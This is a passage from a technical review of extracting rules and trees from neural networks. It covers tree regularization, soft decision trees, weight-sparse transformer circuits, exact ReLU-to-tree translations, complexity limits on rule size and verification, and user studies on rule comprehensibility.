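The rules also don't fit together, because the search chooses new thresholds for each unit it describes. One final rule might test whether hidden unit 7 exceeds 0.2, and another whether it exceeds 0.6, while the rule for unit 7 predicts whether it exceeds 0.4. Using one threshold per unit would solve this, but Odense and d'Avila Garcez did not measure how much this would reduce fidelity.

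On MNIST, the short final rules also refer to units in the 128-unit layer, which was the hardest to describe. Odense and d'Avila Garcez suggest explaining these units with other methods, such as pictures of the image regions that matter most to each unit.

### Rules about filters and image patches

Single pixels mean very little to a reader, so rules for image networks need larger units, such as the filters in a convolutional layer. ERIC (Townsend, Kasioumis and Inakoshi, 2020) treats each filter as on or off and extracts rules about which filters are on. People then have to work out what each filter responds to and name it. NeSyFOLD (Padalkar, Wang and Gupta, 2024) names the filters automatically, but only if someone has already marked the objects in the images, such as the beds in pictures of bedrooms.

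Boutay, Leblanc and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining CNN Classifications Using Small Patches*, avoided this labelling by writing rules about small squares of the image. They trained one network to predict an image's class from a single patch, usually 7 by 7 pixels, and its position. A second network then classified the whole image from its pixels and all the patch predictions. The extracted rules describe the second network. One rule for the digit 0 requires three patches to look enough like part of a 0 and one pixel to be dark. It covers 3,362 training images and makes no errors on the training or test data.

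The table gives the results for handwritten digits, for CIFAR-10 (colour photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles) and for telling happy faces from others.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Happy faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 1,825 | 22,233 | 7,277 |
| Average terms per rule | 3.2 | 4.0 | 3.8 |
| Average training images covered per rule | 473 | 6 | 23 |
| Reported fidelity on test images | 99.1% | 76.6% | 91.5% |
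| Test images that no rule covers | 2.1% | 24.4% | 16.0% |
| Fidelity on the covered images | 99.0% | 69.0% | 89.9% |

The last row follows from the two above it, because Boutay and colleagues count an image as agreement when no rule covers it. On CIFAR-10, the rules themselves matched the network on only 52% of all test images.

Each rule is short, but there is almost one for every two CIFAR-10 training images. Boutay and colleagues explain that a cat or a truck can appear in many positions, sizes and orientations, while digits usually sit in the middle of the image. They also required the rules to cover every training image with perfect fidelity, which encourages rules that fit only a few images. One truck rule covers seven training images, and two of its conditions test whether patches look like part of a frog or a ship. Such conditions are also hard to interpret because they depend on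 the patch network, which classified only a third of CIFAR-10 patches correctly.

### Explaining a network or building another

Boutay and colleagues built the network that their rules describe. It was 92.65% accurate on CIFAR-10, compared with an average of 92.87% for VGG-16, a standard image network, so adapting the network to the rules barely reduced accuracy. But two networks with those error rates could disagree on up to 14.5% of images, so rules for one do not necessarily explain the other.

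The same applies whenever researchers change a network to make it easier to describe. They may show that a network can do the task well and have a short description, which is very useful to anyone who can choose which network to use. But explaining a network already in use still requires evidence that the old and new networks behave alike.

### Training a network to resemble a small tree

Wu, Hughes and colleagues (2017), in *Beyond Sparsity*, made the extracted tree part of the network's training. Their method, tree regularization, minimises

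prediction error + λ × average path length.

Path length is the average number of tests an input goes through before reaching a leaf in a decision tree fitted to the network's current answers. A larger λ favours networks that shorter trees can imitate. Path length measures the work of following one decision, not of reading the whole tree. The exact tree for the 3-of-5 unit has 19 nodes, but its average path on uniform inputs is only about four tests.

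Ordinary training adjusts each weight according to how a slight change in it would affect the penalty, and growing a tree doesn't provide this information. Wu, Hughes and colleagues therefore trained a second, small network to estimate the path length from the first network's weights, refitting it periodically during training. On a speech task, this less than doubled the training time.

The experiments mostly used recurrent networks, which process a series of measurements step by step, to make predictions about patients with sepsis or HIV and to recognise certain speech sounds. They measured accuracy by AUC, where 0.5 means guessing and 1 is perfect. For sepsis, at average path lengths of two to ten, tree regularization gave an AUC 0.05 to 0.1 higher than standard penalties on the weights did. It also usually did better than decision trees learned directly from the data.

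These gains apply when the tree has to be short. Without that limit, a network can be more accurate. A tree-regularized network that predicted which sepsis patients would need mechanical ventilation needed an average path of 60 tests to reach an AUC of 0.88. Wu, Hughes and colleagues consider trees with paths of up to 25 tests small enough to follow by hand, so keeping the tree that short would have lowered the AUC. Combining the network with a simpler model that sorts each patient's hours into a few states cut the path to 28 tests, but the reader then has to understand the simpler model too. When predicting whether HIV patients would have trouble keeping to their treatment, every method did poorly with short paths.

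The trees also didn't match the networks exactly, even though training had encouraged a match. Their fidelity on test data ranged from 81% to 93% across 12 prediction tasks.

An intensive-care doctor found the ventilation tree sensible but thought it odd that the tree for deaths in hospital gave some young patients with no organ failure a high risk and others with organ failure a low one. People hope to discover such patterns in a network by extracting rules, but fidelity was lowest for this outcome, at 81%, so the pattern may come from the tree and not from the network.

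Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues (2019) accept in *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization* that, for some problems, there may be no network that is both accurate and close to one small tree. They therefore divide the inputs into regions that experts already recognise, such as surgical and non-surgical patients, and train the network to resemble a small tree in each region. Each tree can stay short, but there are more of them to read.

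### Retraining before extraction

Training can also prepare a network for decompositional extraction. González, Loza Mencía and Fürnkranz (2017), in *Re-Training Deep Neural Networks to Facilitate Boolean Concept Extraction*, trained networks to compute 20 known logical formulas, then retrained them in two ways before running a version of DeepRED:

- Pruning removes one connection at a time and retrains the network. The connection stays out if accuracy remains within one percentage point of the original.
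- Polarising penalises intermediate activations, so that hidden units move towards −1 or 1. The penalty grows until accuracy starts to fall.

In one example, the formula is true if x1, x3 and x5 are on, or if x2 is on and x0, x3, x4 and x5 are off. The rules extracted from the original network needed 35 terms to describe the first hidden layer as a function of the inputs. After the network was polarised and pruned, eight terms were enough, and substituting them into the rules for the later layers gives exactly the original formula.

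The two kinds of retraining partly worked against each other. Pruning removed a large share of the connections, but the remaining units then used more of their activation range because each had to carry more information. Rules that treated these units as either on or off were clearly less accurate. Polarising the units first fixed that problem but left fewer connections that could be pruned.

So in most cases, retraining gave simpler rules and lowered accuracy by at most one point. When González and colleagues extracted rules using a quarter of the possible inputs, for 16 of the 20 formulas the rules from pruned networks were also more accurate on the remaining inputs than a tree learned directly from the data. But these formulas all had short descriptions already, and the networks had learned them perfectly.

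No version of the method did better than chance on new inputs when applied to networks that had learned the eight-input XOR function through training. DeepRED had recovered the exact rules for this function, but from a hand-built network whose neat pairwise structure made it easy to describe. Pruning the trained networks did not produce that structure.

### Soft decision trees

Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, trained a decision tree to replace a neural network. Each internal node computes a weighted sum of all the inputs and converts it into a probability of taking the right-hand branch. Each leaf holds fixed probabilities for the classes. Because the branches are probabilities, training can adjust the whole tree at once, as it does for a network. The tree learns from a mixture of the correct labels and the network's predictions. To classify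 an input, it uses the class probabilities at the leaf the input is most likely to reach.

| Task | Network accuracy | Soft tree trained on the data | Soft tree trained with the network's help |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 99.21% | 94.45% | 96.76% |
| Letters | 95.9% (several networks combined) | 78.0% | 81.0% |

Training the tree on the network's predictions closed about half of the accuracy gap between them on MNIST, but only three of 18 points on letters. Frosst and Hinton don't report fidelity, but the accuracies imply that the MNIST tree agreed with the network on 96.0% to 97.6% of images, and that the letters tree agreed with the combined networks on 76.9% to 85.1%.

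The tree is also large. A full tree eight tests deep has 255 internal nodes, and on MNIST each has 784 weights, one per pixel. Readers can view each node's weights as a picture, and some of the pictures near the bottom of the tree are easy to understand. One node separates 3s from 8s by checking the two places where extra strokes would turn a 3 into an 8. The inputs in the letters data are numerical measurements, so the weights can't be viewed as pictures, and readers face the same difficulty as with oblique rules.

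### Weight-sparse transformers

The newest work applies similar ideas to transformers, the kind of network behind current language models. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers to predict Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero, gradually reducing the number they kept. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

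They then looked for circuits, small groups of connected units that can do a particular task on their own. For each of 20 simple tasks, they searched for the smallest group that still did the task well when they froze every other unit at its average activation. Circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than equally accurate circuits in an ordinary, dense model that predicted code just as well.

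One circuit determines whether a piece of text ends with a single or a double quotation mark. One unit responds to any quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later part of the network uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies the second unit's value. The circuit has nine connections, and a person could restate it as a two-line rule.

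Another circuit estimates how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute the average and cause errors, and it did, both in the full sparse model and in dense models of similar ability. Correctly predicting a new failure is better evidence for an explanation than agreement on familiar examples.

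Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of comparable ability. For a given total size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Enlarging the model while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improves both, but Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, still lists the computation required and the size limit as open problems. Gao and colleagues do not expect sparse models ever to match the most capable dense ones.

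### How much of a sparse model is readable?

A few clear circuits could be exceptions, so Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested random samples of nonzero weights. For each weight, a language model wrote short programs describing the text where that weight matters. A description passed if it applied to no more than half of the text and accounted for at least 75% of the weight's effect, and if the places it excluded accounted for at most 25%.

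On new text, 15% of the weights sampled from a model by Gao and colleagues reliably passed the test. For two models trained on simple stories, the figure was 9.6% in the sparse model and 1.5% in its dense counterpart. In Pythia-70m, an ordinary small language model, it was 0.4%. So sparse training makes short descriptions far more common, but most of the nonzero weights still have no short description that passes.

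The circuits may also be less faithful than they look. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, reproduced the finding that sparse models usually have smaller circuits, then searched for a circuit that could do a nonsense task, continuing with "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The search found a circuit of about 30 units that was over 95% accurate, compared with about ten units for a sensible version of the task.

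Drori also searched for circuits that choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two people in a sentence, using only examples with one man and one woman. A circuit can succeed on these by choosing the pronoun that doesn't match the second person. On sentences with two people of the same gender, the full model gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 81%, but many of the circuits gave it almost none, even though they agreed with the model on the examples used to find them.

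These results are evidence against the search method, not sparse training itself. Drori set the unused units to zero, while Gao and colleagues froze them at their averages. Drori suspects that using averages would give more faithful circuits, but the circuits for the simple pronoun task would then have about 100 units instead of about ten. The smallest circuits may therefore be small partly because they are less faithful.

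### Cheaper sparsity and existing models

*Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) limits the number of active units instead of the number of nonzero weights. Its main model has five layers and was trained on children's stories. In each layer, only eight of the 8,192 units in the main processing block can be active at a time. A language model wrote a description of each sampled unit, then used it to guess which new passages would activate that unit. Its guesses were right 86.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for units in a dense model that predicted text equally well and 50% by chance.

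The more readable model was eight times as wide as that dense model, which needed only 1,024 units per layer. Across the models Korznikov and colleagues trained, cutting the number of active units from 64 to eight required about 2.3 times the width to predict text equally well. This seems to require far fewer resources than sparse weights, but all the models tested were very small.

Larger models can be made partly sparse after ordinary training. *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Draye, Lei and colleagues, 2025) retrained models with up to seven billion weights to keep only about 0.4% of the connections in their attention layers, which pass information between words. The models still predicted text as well as before, but this doesn't show that they reach their answers in the same way as the originals.

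Gao and colleagues tried to connect a sparse model to an existing dense one without changing the dense one. They trained the sparse model together with "bridges", which translate the activations of one model into those of the other at every layer. The training aimed to keep the dense model's predictions nearly the same when a translated activation replaced one of its own.

Gao and colleagues then changed one unit in the sparse model, translated the change and applied it to the dense model. Changing the unit for the type of quotation mark made the dense model much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single mark. Changing a unit that distinguishes lines ending in a colon had a weaker effect. They call these results, which cover two features of a four-layer model, preliminary. The results suggest that a sparse model can help explain an existing network if it is trained to match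 that network's computation as well as its answers.

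## Must a faithful rule set be large?

Comparing extraction methods can't show that a faithful rule set must be large, because a shorter one might exist that no method has found. Proofs can settle part of the question. The most common kind of network can always be translated exactly into a tree, though the tree can be enormous. For some functions, every exact set of plain rules is enormous too. For ordinary trained networks, the evidence so far on how large a rule set must be comes from experiments.

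### Every ReLU network is a tree

If we know which units in a ReLU network are active (have a positive sum), we can reduce the whole network to a single weighted sum of the inputs, because inactive units contribute nothing and active units pass on their sums unchanged.

For a network with two hidden layers, the output is

f(x) = W₃D₂(W₂D₁(W₁x + b₁) + b₂) + b₃,

where the W's hold the weights and the b's are constants. D₁ and D₂ hold a 1 for each active unit and a 0 for each inactive one. The list of active and inactive units is the activation pattern. All inputs with the same pattern form a region with flat sides, and within that region the D's are fixed, so f is linear.

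Lee and Jaakkola (2019), in *Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks*, give a small example that shows how this becomes a tree. The first unit's sum is x1 − x2 + 1. The second unit receives both inputs and the first unit's output, and its sum depends on whether the first unit is active:

- If the first unit is inactive, the second unit's sum is −4x1 + x2 + 4.
- If the first unit is active, the second unit's sum is −3x2 + 8.

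The tree therefore first tests whether x1 − x2 + 1 is at least zero. Each branch then applies its own version of the second test, so the tree has three tests and four leaves for two units.

Each additional unit adds a level to the tree and can double the number of leaves, so M units can represent a tree with 2^M leaves and 2^M − 1 tests. Twenty units can give over a million leaves. Lee and Jaakkola prove this for networks that give one fixed answer per region. An ordinary ReLU classifier needs one more test at each leaf, to check whether that region's weighted sum exceeds the class threshold.

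The tree is larger than the network but contains no extra information. All of its 2^M − 1 tests come from the same M units, and the tree represents separately every combination that the network handles with shared weights.

Villani and McBurney (2023), in *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks*, prove that every feedforward ReLU network equals a tree of this kind, with a linear formula at each leaf. They also point out that some activation patterns can't occur. With two inputs, for example, each unit in the first hidden layer divides the plane along a straight line. Ten lines divide a plane into at most 56 pieces, so ten such units can produce at most 56 of the 1,024 conceivable patterns. With ten or more inputs, all 1,024 are possible.

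### How large are exact trees in practice?

In *Towards Interpretable ANNs*, Nguyen, Kasmarik and Abbass (2020) built exact trees for networks with two hidden layers of five units. Their method, EC-DT, adds one test per unit, layer by layer. It then rewrites each path as conditions on the inputs and deletes any rule whose conditions contradict each other.

Across 20 problems, the trees matched the networks on every test case. The trees averaged between about 10 and 282 rules, far fewer than the 1,024 activation patterns that ten units allow. But Nguyen and colleagues pruned the trees after building them, so these counts may leave out regions that contained no data.

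Building a tree for networks trained on a particle physics problem took 1.94 seconds with 10 hidden units, 34 minutes with 20 and about 24 days with 30. Each additional 10 units multiplied the time by roughly 1,000, close to the 2^10 that the theory predicts. At that rate, 40 units would take more than 60 years.

Explaining one decision exactly takes much less computation than describing all the regions at once. For a single input, EC-DT only records which units are active and writes out the conditions for that pattern, which took 0.0035 seconds on average.

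Even one exact rule is hard to read. On a problem that asks whether a colour is human skin, one rule has 11 conditions on the amounts of blue, green and red. The first is

−0.47B + 1.51G + 0.04R > −5.23,

and the other ten look much the same. The rule contains 44 numbers, while the entire network has only 56 weights and constants. The corresponding rule from the tree learner C5 is "IF B > 92 and G ≤ 157 and R > 231 THEN skin".

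Villani and McBurney write that computing the exact tree "allows us to fully comprehend the global behaviour of the network". That is hard to accept for rules like this one, because a reader can follow the arithmetic for a given colour but could do the same with the network itself.

### Exact rules for categories

Exact rules are easier to read when every input is a category, because their conditions can list categories instead of using weighted sums. *NN2Rules* (Lal and Mithal, 2022) describes each unit as a list of cases, with a linear formula for each.

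They illustrate this with a network that classifies a tomato as ripe or not from its colour (red or yellow) and size (small, medium or big). Both hidden units output 1 if the tomato is red and either medium or big, and 0 otherwise. The network classifies the tomato as ripe if the two outputs add up to at least 1. So two rules describe the network exactly: a tomato is ripe if it is red and medium, or if it is red and big.

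Lal and Mithal then extracted exact rules from networks with hidden layers of six and three units. They also tried keeping only the rules that at least one training example satisfied and answering "no" when no rule applied.

| Data set | Possible inputs | Exact rules | Rules kept | Fidelity of kept rules | Fidelity where the network is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 108,864 | 12,802 | 553 | 99.2% | 98.2% |
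| Contraception | 18,432 | 2,064 | 134 | 95.9% | 93.3% |
| Nursery admission | 12,960 | 280 | 242 | 98.5% | 53.1% |
| Car acceptability | 1,728 | 182 | 163 | 94.5% | 53.8% |

On the income data, dropping 96% of the rules lowered fidelity by less than one point. Most of the exact list covers combinations of attributes, such as age and occupation, that hardly ever occur but must be included for the list to be exact.

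Lal and Mithal conclude that users can safely prune the lists to make them easier to understand. This conclusion calls for caution because, on the nursery and car data, the shortened lists reproduced only about half of the network's mistakes (last column), although they dropped only 38 and 19 rules.

The exact lists are also longer than they need to be. NN2Rules always lists the inputs in the same order, which makes it much faster to combine the rules for different units. But a rule that needs only the fifth input then has to specify the first four as well, so one short rule becomes many long ones. Lal and Mithal acknowledge this problem. An exact description of the income network therefore needs at most 12,802 rules, and possibly far fewer.

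### Parity: when every plain description is long

Showing that a function needs a large rule set requires ruling out every smaller one. This is possible for parity, which is 1 if an odd number of inputs are 1. Eight-input parity is the XOR function that DeepRED recovered from a hand-built network.

In the eight-input parity problem, switching any one input changes the answer. A plain rule that leaves out an input therefore covers equal numbers of odd and even cases, so it can't be correct. Every correct rule must mention all eight inputs, so it covers only one case. There are 128 odd cases, which is why DeepRED's 128 rules of eight terms each were the fewest possible. For 20 inputs, an exact description takes 524,288 rules of 20 terms each.

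Allowing some errors barely shrinks a tree with single-input tests. Any leaf reached without testing all eight inputs contains equal numbers of odd and even cases, so its answer is right for exactly half of them. If no path tests all eight inputs, the tree's fidelity on uniform inputs is exactly 50%, however many nodes it has.

Now suppose that L of the 256 possible inputs reach leaves where the tree has tested everything. The tree can be right on all of those and on half of the rest, so its fidelity is at most

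(L + (256 − L)/2) / 256 = 1/2 + L/512.

Reaching 95% fidelity requires L to be at least 230.4, or about 230 of the 256 full-depth leaves. The smallest such tree has 233 nodes, while an exact tree has 255. High fidelity therefore requires a large tree for this function, in this language and on uniform inputs.

The result changes if the rules can use other kinds of conditions. An m-of-n test can check whether at least four inputs are on, for example, and further tests can narrow down the exact number. A tree of eight such tests is enough, and no example goes through more than four of them. TREPAN could not find this tree, because it doesn't let an input appear in more than one m-of-n test on the same path.

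Rules that can refer to intermediate results are shorter still. They can combine values two at a time, as the hand-built network did, and each combination takes two rules with two terms each.

| Exact description of eight-input parity | Size |
|---|---|
| Plain rules | 128 rules, 1,024 terms |
| Tree with single-input tests | 255 nodes |
| Tree with m-of-n tests | 8 nodes, 64 listed conditions |
| Plain rules with six intermediate results | 14 rules, 28 terms |

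The distribution of inputs matters just as much. Suppose each input is on only 2% of the time, independently of the others. Usually none are on, and when any are, it is usually only one. A tree that outputs 1 at the first input it tests that is on has eight nodes and agrees with parity 99.0% of the time.

### Large exactly, small approximately

Other functions need a large tree for an exact match, but a very small tree is almost always right, even on uniformly distributed inputs. One example is a function of 16 inputs that outputs x1 unless x2 to x8 are all on, in which case it outputs the parity of x9 to x16.

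An exact tree with single-input tests needs at least 255 nodes, because it has to compute parity when the exception applies. But the exception applies to only one input in 128, and copying x1 is still right for half of those inputs. A one-node tree that tests x1 therefore has a fidelity of 99.6%.

So even when an exact description must be exponentially large, an approximate one may still be small. Its size depends on how much of the network's complicated behaviour falls on inputs that are likely to occur. The income network is more like this example than like parity, since 553 of its 12,802 rules were enough for 99.2% fidelity.

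The 99.6% would still mislead someone who cared about the exception, because the one-node tree doesn't show that there is one and is no better than chance when the exception applies.

### Finding the shortest rules

Even if a short rule set exists, finding it may take too much computation. Golea (1996) studied this problem in *On the complexity of rule extraction from neural networks and network-querying*.

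There is probably no efficient method that always finds the smallest exact rule set. Suppose the default answer is "do not fire". The smallest rule set is then empty exactly when the network never fires, so a program that always found it could be used to check whether any input makes a given network fire. Because networks can encode logical formulas, the same program could be used to check whether a formula can ever be true. This is the satisfiability problem, which is NP-complete. No known algorithm solves every case efficiently, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

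Finding the smallest set of plain rules that matches a network's answers is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as satisfiability, even when the answer to every possible input is known. Practical methods use shortcuts that can return more rules than necessary.

The problem also arises for neural networks themselves. *NP-Hardness of Minimizing Neurons in Two-Hidden-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) proves that finding the smallest number of hidden units for such a network is NP-hard, even if it has only one input and one output.

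### Checking a rule

Checking an extracted rule can be just as hard. *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2025) proves that deciding whether a plain, oblique or m-of-n rule always holds for a ReLU network is co-NP-complete. A single counterexample shows that a rule is false, but a true rule may have no proof short enough to check efficiently.

Wurm's argument builds a network from a logical formula made of clauses, each of which requires at least one of three conditions to hold:

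1. Each variable in the formula becomes an input between 0 and 1. Values above 1/2 lean towards true and values below 1/2 lean towards false.
2. For each clause, a group of units adds up how far its three conditions hold, with a maximum of 1.
3. The output unit adds up the clauses and subtracts one less than the number of clauses. It reaches 1 only if every clause reaches 1.

The rule "IF every input is between 0 and 1 THEN the output is below 1" is true exactly when nothing can satisfy the formula. The rule is short and easy to read, but checking it means solving the satisfiability problem.

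Once we specify which units are active, the network is linear, and finding a counterexample only requires solving a set of linear inequalities, which computers can do efficiently. The full search is difficult because there may be exponentially many activation patterns to try.

Wurm also considers whether a rule set is complete, meaning it allows only one output for each input. For a network that outputs numbers, no finite, consistent set of the rules in this study is complete unless the network always gives the same output. The rules can restrict an output to a range, but they can't set it equal to a formula. An exact tree avoids this limit by putting a linear formula at each leaf. A classifier has only a few possible answers, so the limit doesn't apply to its final decisions.

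### Proving one rule at a time

Wurm knew of no earlier attempt to verify extracted rules, but Thrun's *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations* (1995) had presented one 30 years before. Thrun's method, validity interval analysis, tries to prove a rule by showing that a counterexample is impossible:

1. Assume that the inputs satisfy the premise but the network gives a different answer from the rule.
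2. Give every unit a range of possible outputs. The premise sets the ranges for the inputs, the assumed wrong answer sets the range for the output, and each hidden unit starts with 0 to 1.
3. Work forward through the layers, using linear programming to find the lowest and highest value each unit can take. Narrow its range if possible.
4. Work backward through the layers in the same way.
5. Repeat until the ranges stop changing. If a contradiction appears, no counterexample exists and the rule is proved.

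In a simple case, two hidden units, h1 and h2, pass on their sums unchanged, and both copy an input x between 0 and 1. The output unit fires if h1 − h2 is greater than −0.3. It always fires, because the difference is always zero.

To prove this, assume that the output unit doesn't fire. Then h2 must exceed h1 by at least 0.3, so h1 is at most 0.7 and h2 is at least 0.3. Both equal x, so x and both hidden units must be between 0.3 and 0.7. On the next pass, h2 must still exceed h1 by at least 0.3, so h1 is at most 0.4 and h2 is at least 0.6. Now x would have to be at most 0.4 and at least 0.6, which is impossible, so the output unit always fires.

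#### Where the bounds become loose

The method can fail to prove a true rule because it analyses each layer of weights separately and passes on only a range for each unit, which loses information about how the units vary together.

For example, a network could have inputs s and t between 0 and 1, and three hidden units with outputs 1 − (s + t)/2, 1/2 + (s − t)/2 and t. These outputs always add up to 1.5, so an output unit that fires whenever their total exceeds 1.2 will always fire.

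Assume again that it doesn't. The total is then at most 1.2, but any one hidden unit could still have any value from 0 to 1 if the others were low enough. As s and t vary, each hidden unit also takes every value from 0 to 1. No range gets narrower, so the analysis stops without proving the rule, even though the rule is true.

Thrun acknowledges that this can make the method miss correct rules. Analysing several layers together would give tighter bounds, but he warns that efficient ways of doing so might accept false rules.

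#### The robot arm

Thrun tested the method on a network that had learned how the joint angles of a robot arm determine the position of its tip. The rules had to distinguish safe angles from those that would make the arm hit the table. The method started from a random position and gradually widened each joint's range for as long as it could still prove the rule.

Some of the rules were simple. One classifies the arm as safe if the second joint is at 90.5° or less and the third is at 27.3° or less, regardless of the other three joints' angles. It covers 17.1% of all possible positions.

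| Number of rules | Share of positions covered |
|---|---|
| 10 | 30.2% |
| 100 | 47.8% |
| 1,000 | 61.6% |
| 10,000 | 84.4% |

(Thrun's text says that 11 rules cover more than half the positions, which doesn't fit these figures.)

The rules never contradict the network, but they leave some positions without an answer. Thrun found that rules for positions near the boundary between safe and unsafe were much more specific. The boundary is curved and each rule covers a box with straight sides, so no finite number of these rules can cover every position. This is another limit that depends on the rule language, and it applies only to a perfect match. A finite set of boxes can cover any share of the positions short of all of them.

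Thrun doubted that anyone would ever find a way to turn arbitrary networks into compact and accurate rules. "Neural networks are their own best description", he wrote. He is probably right about some networks. But his doubt concerns arbitrary networks, and people usually want to explain a network trained for a particular task.

### What trained networks need

Parity and Wurm's networks are worst cases. They show that no method can produce short, faithful rules for every network, or efficiently check every rule. Networks trained on real data may not be this difficult, because real data often have regularities that a network can learn and a few rules can express.

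Long extracted rule sets don't prove that a trained network needs long rules, either. The method may have missed a shorter set, as ECLAIRE did on the MAGIC physics data. A proof would have to rule out every shorter set, as the argument about parity does, and none of these experiments includes such a proof.

The experiments show that trained networks differ a great deal. The table compares C5's single-input rules with EC-DT's weighted-sum rules, which matched the network on every test case. All figures are averages from Nguyen and colleagues.

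| Problem | C5 fidelity | C5 rules | Conditions per C5 rule | EC-DT rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupancy of a room | 99.95% | 2.5 | 1.2 | 13.5 |
| Skin colour | 91.9% | 48 | 2.6 | 29 |
| Balance scale | 84.6% | 19 | 2.9 | 20 |
| Particle physics (HIGGS) | 84.9% | 86 | 6.7 | 110 |
| Driving sheep | 92.7% | 1,098 | 5.3 | 282 |

For room occupancy, two or three rules, usually with one condition each, match the network on nearly every test case. The exact description of the network has more rules, each with 11 weighted sums, and raises fidelity by only 0.05 points.

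In the sheep problem, by contrast, the network controls a simulated sheepdog, and its decisions depend on the relative positions of the dog, the sheep and the target. C5 needed nearly four times as many rules as EC-DT and still disagreed with the network on 7.3% of the test cases. Weighted sums shorten the rule list but make each rule harder to read.

Nguyen and colleagues suggest, based on plots of a few data sets, that simple rules work best when a straight boundary separates the classes. This can't be the whole explanation, because rules that test one input at a time need many small steps to follow a slanted straight boundary. For simple rules to work well, the boundary must also line up with the input axes, or most of the data must lie far enough from it that a rough approximation is good enough.

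The sheep figures also depend on the positions tested. The researchers had no test data for this problem, so they measured fidelity on random positions in the field. A dog that is already driving the flock would encounter a narrower range of positions, and a much smaller rule set might match the network on those positions.

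## Are shorter rule sets easier for people to understand?

The comparisons described so far used size as a proxy for comprehensibility, but for a long time hardly anyone tested that assumption on people. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim, 2018) quotes a complaint from 2000 that no study had shown that people find smaller models more comprehensible.

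Later experiments had mixed results, partly because they tested different tasks. Someone reading a rule set may want to work out its output for one case, predict what the network will do on new cases, find the network's errors, or decide whether to believe the rules. The size of the rule set affects each task differently.

### Working out one decision

The best evidence that shorter descriptions are easier to understand comes from experiments in which people applied a model by hand. Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues (2011), in *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule based predictive models*, gave business students models in these three formats. The students classified cases, checked whether statements agreed with a model, and judged whether two models were equivalent. They were slower, less accurate and less confident with larger models, although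 the pattern was weaker in parts of the study. They did best with decision tables. None of the students had used any of the formats before.

*Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) tested which kinds of complexity slow people down. The researchers wrote small rule sets about which foods or medicines suit an alien, so that nobody could answer from prior knowledge. Participants had to work out a recommendation, check a suggested one, or say whether changing one fact about the alien would make a suggestion right or wrong. The researchers recruited 900 people online but kept only 367, mainly because the others failed the practice questions. The results therefore describe people who were fairly comfortable with logic.

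The table gives the estimated change in the time people took to reach a correct answer.

| Change to the rule set | Medicine | Food |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | +1.2 seconds | +1.0 seconds |
| One more term in each conclusion | +2.4 seconds | +1.6 seconds |
| One more intermediate concept | +6.0 seconds | +5.9 seconds |
| Writing concepts out in place instead of naming them | −13.0 seconds | −7.9 seconds |
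| One more repetition of a relevant condition | +1.9 seconds | +0.9 seconds |

Going from two lines to ten added eight or nine seconds, while going from one intermediate concept to five added about 24. Length had a statistically significant effect in only one of the two domains (the paper's text and table disagree about which), and repetition had no significant effect in either. None of these changes significantly affected accuracy. Lage and colleagues had told people to put accuracy before speed, so any extra difficulty probably showed up as longer response times.

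An intermediate concept is a combination of conditions that a rule set can either define once under a name or write out wherever it is needed. People were faster when it was written out, which surprised the researchers. Layered rules such as those of xDNN(ASP) may therefore slow readers down, because readers have to look up the definitions. But the rule sets in this experiment were tiny, and looking up definitions is surely better than reading the millions of rules that substitution can produce.

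For trees, the number of tests a reader has to follow matters more than the size of the whole tree. In *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*, Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016) asked 69 people, including data-mining experts and students, questions about trees that classify animals. In the simplest task, moving the relevant leaf further down the tree significantly increased the time people needed in 13 of 18 comparisons. The number of leaves had a weaker effect. So average path length, which Wu, Hughes and colleagues penalised during training, is probably a better guide than the number of nodes to how hard one decision is to follow.

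Piltaver and colleagues also found that people took longer and made more mistakes when checking a statement that contained a negation. Negation had a larger effect than extra depth or extra leaves. A count of terms treats "x5" and "not x5" as equally easy.

### Predicting the network on new cases

In those experiments the rules or tree were the model. A reader who uses extracted rules can mispredict the network either by misapplying the rules or because the rules disagree with the network.

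Suppose there are two classes, a reader applies the rules correctly with probability a, and the rules have fidelity F. If the two kinds of error are independent, the reader predicts the network correctly with probability

aF + (1 − a)(1 − F).

If people apply a short rule set correctly 98% of the time and its fidelity is 90%, they predict the network's output correctly 88.4% of the time, including cases where their mistakes and the rules' errors cancel out. If they apply a longer set correctly 90% of the time and its fidelity is 95%, the figure is 86.0%. People working by hand would then predict the network more accurately with the shorter set, although a computer would do better with the longer one.

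*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) reports an experiment on how much inaccuracy readers can tolerate. People saw explanations of an AI system's decisions about time series, and the explanations were 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% correct, depending on the group. Afterwards, 14 people in the 100% group could state the system's decision rule, compared with 17 in the 85% group, 4 in the 70% group and 2 in the 55% group. Lowering correctness to 85% did no visible harm, but at 70% and 55% almost no one could find the rule. These explanations were not extracted rule sets, so the percentages don't translate directly into fidelity.

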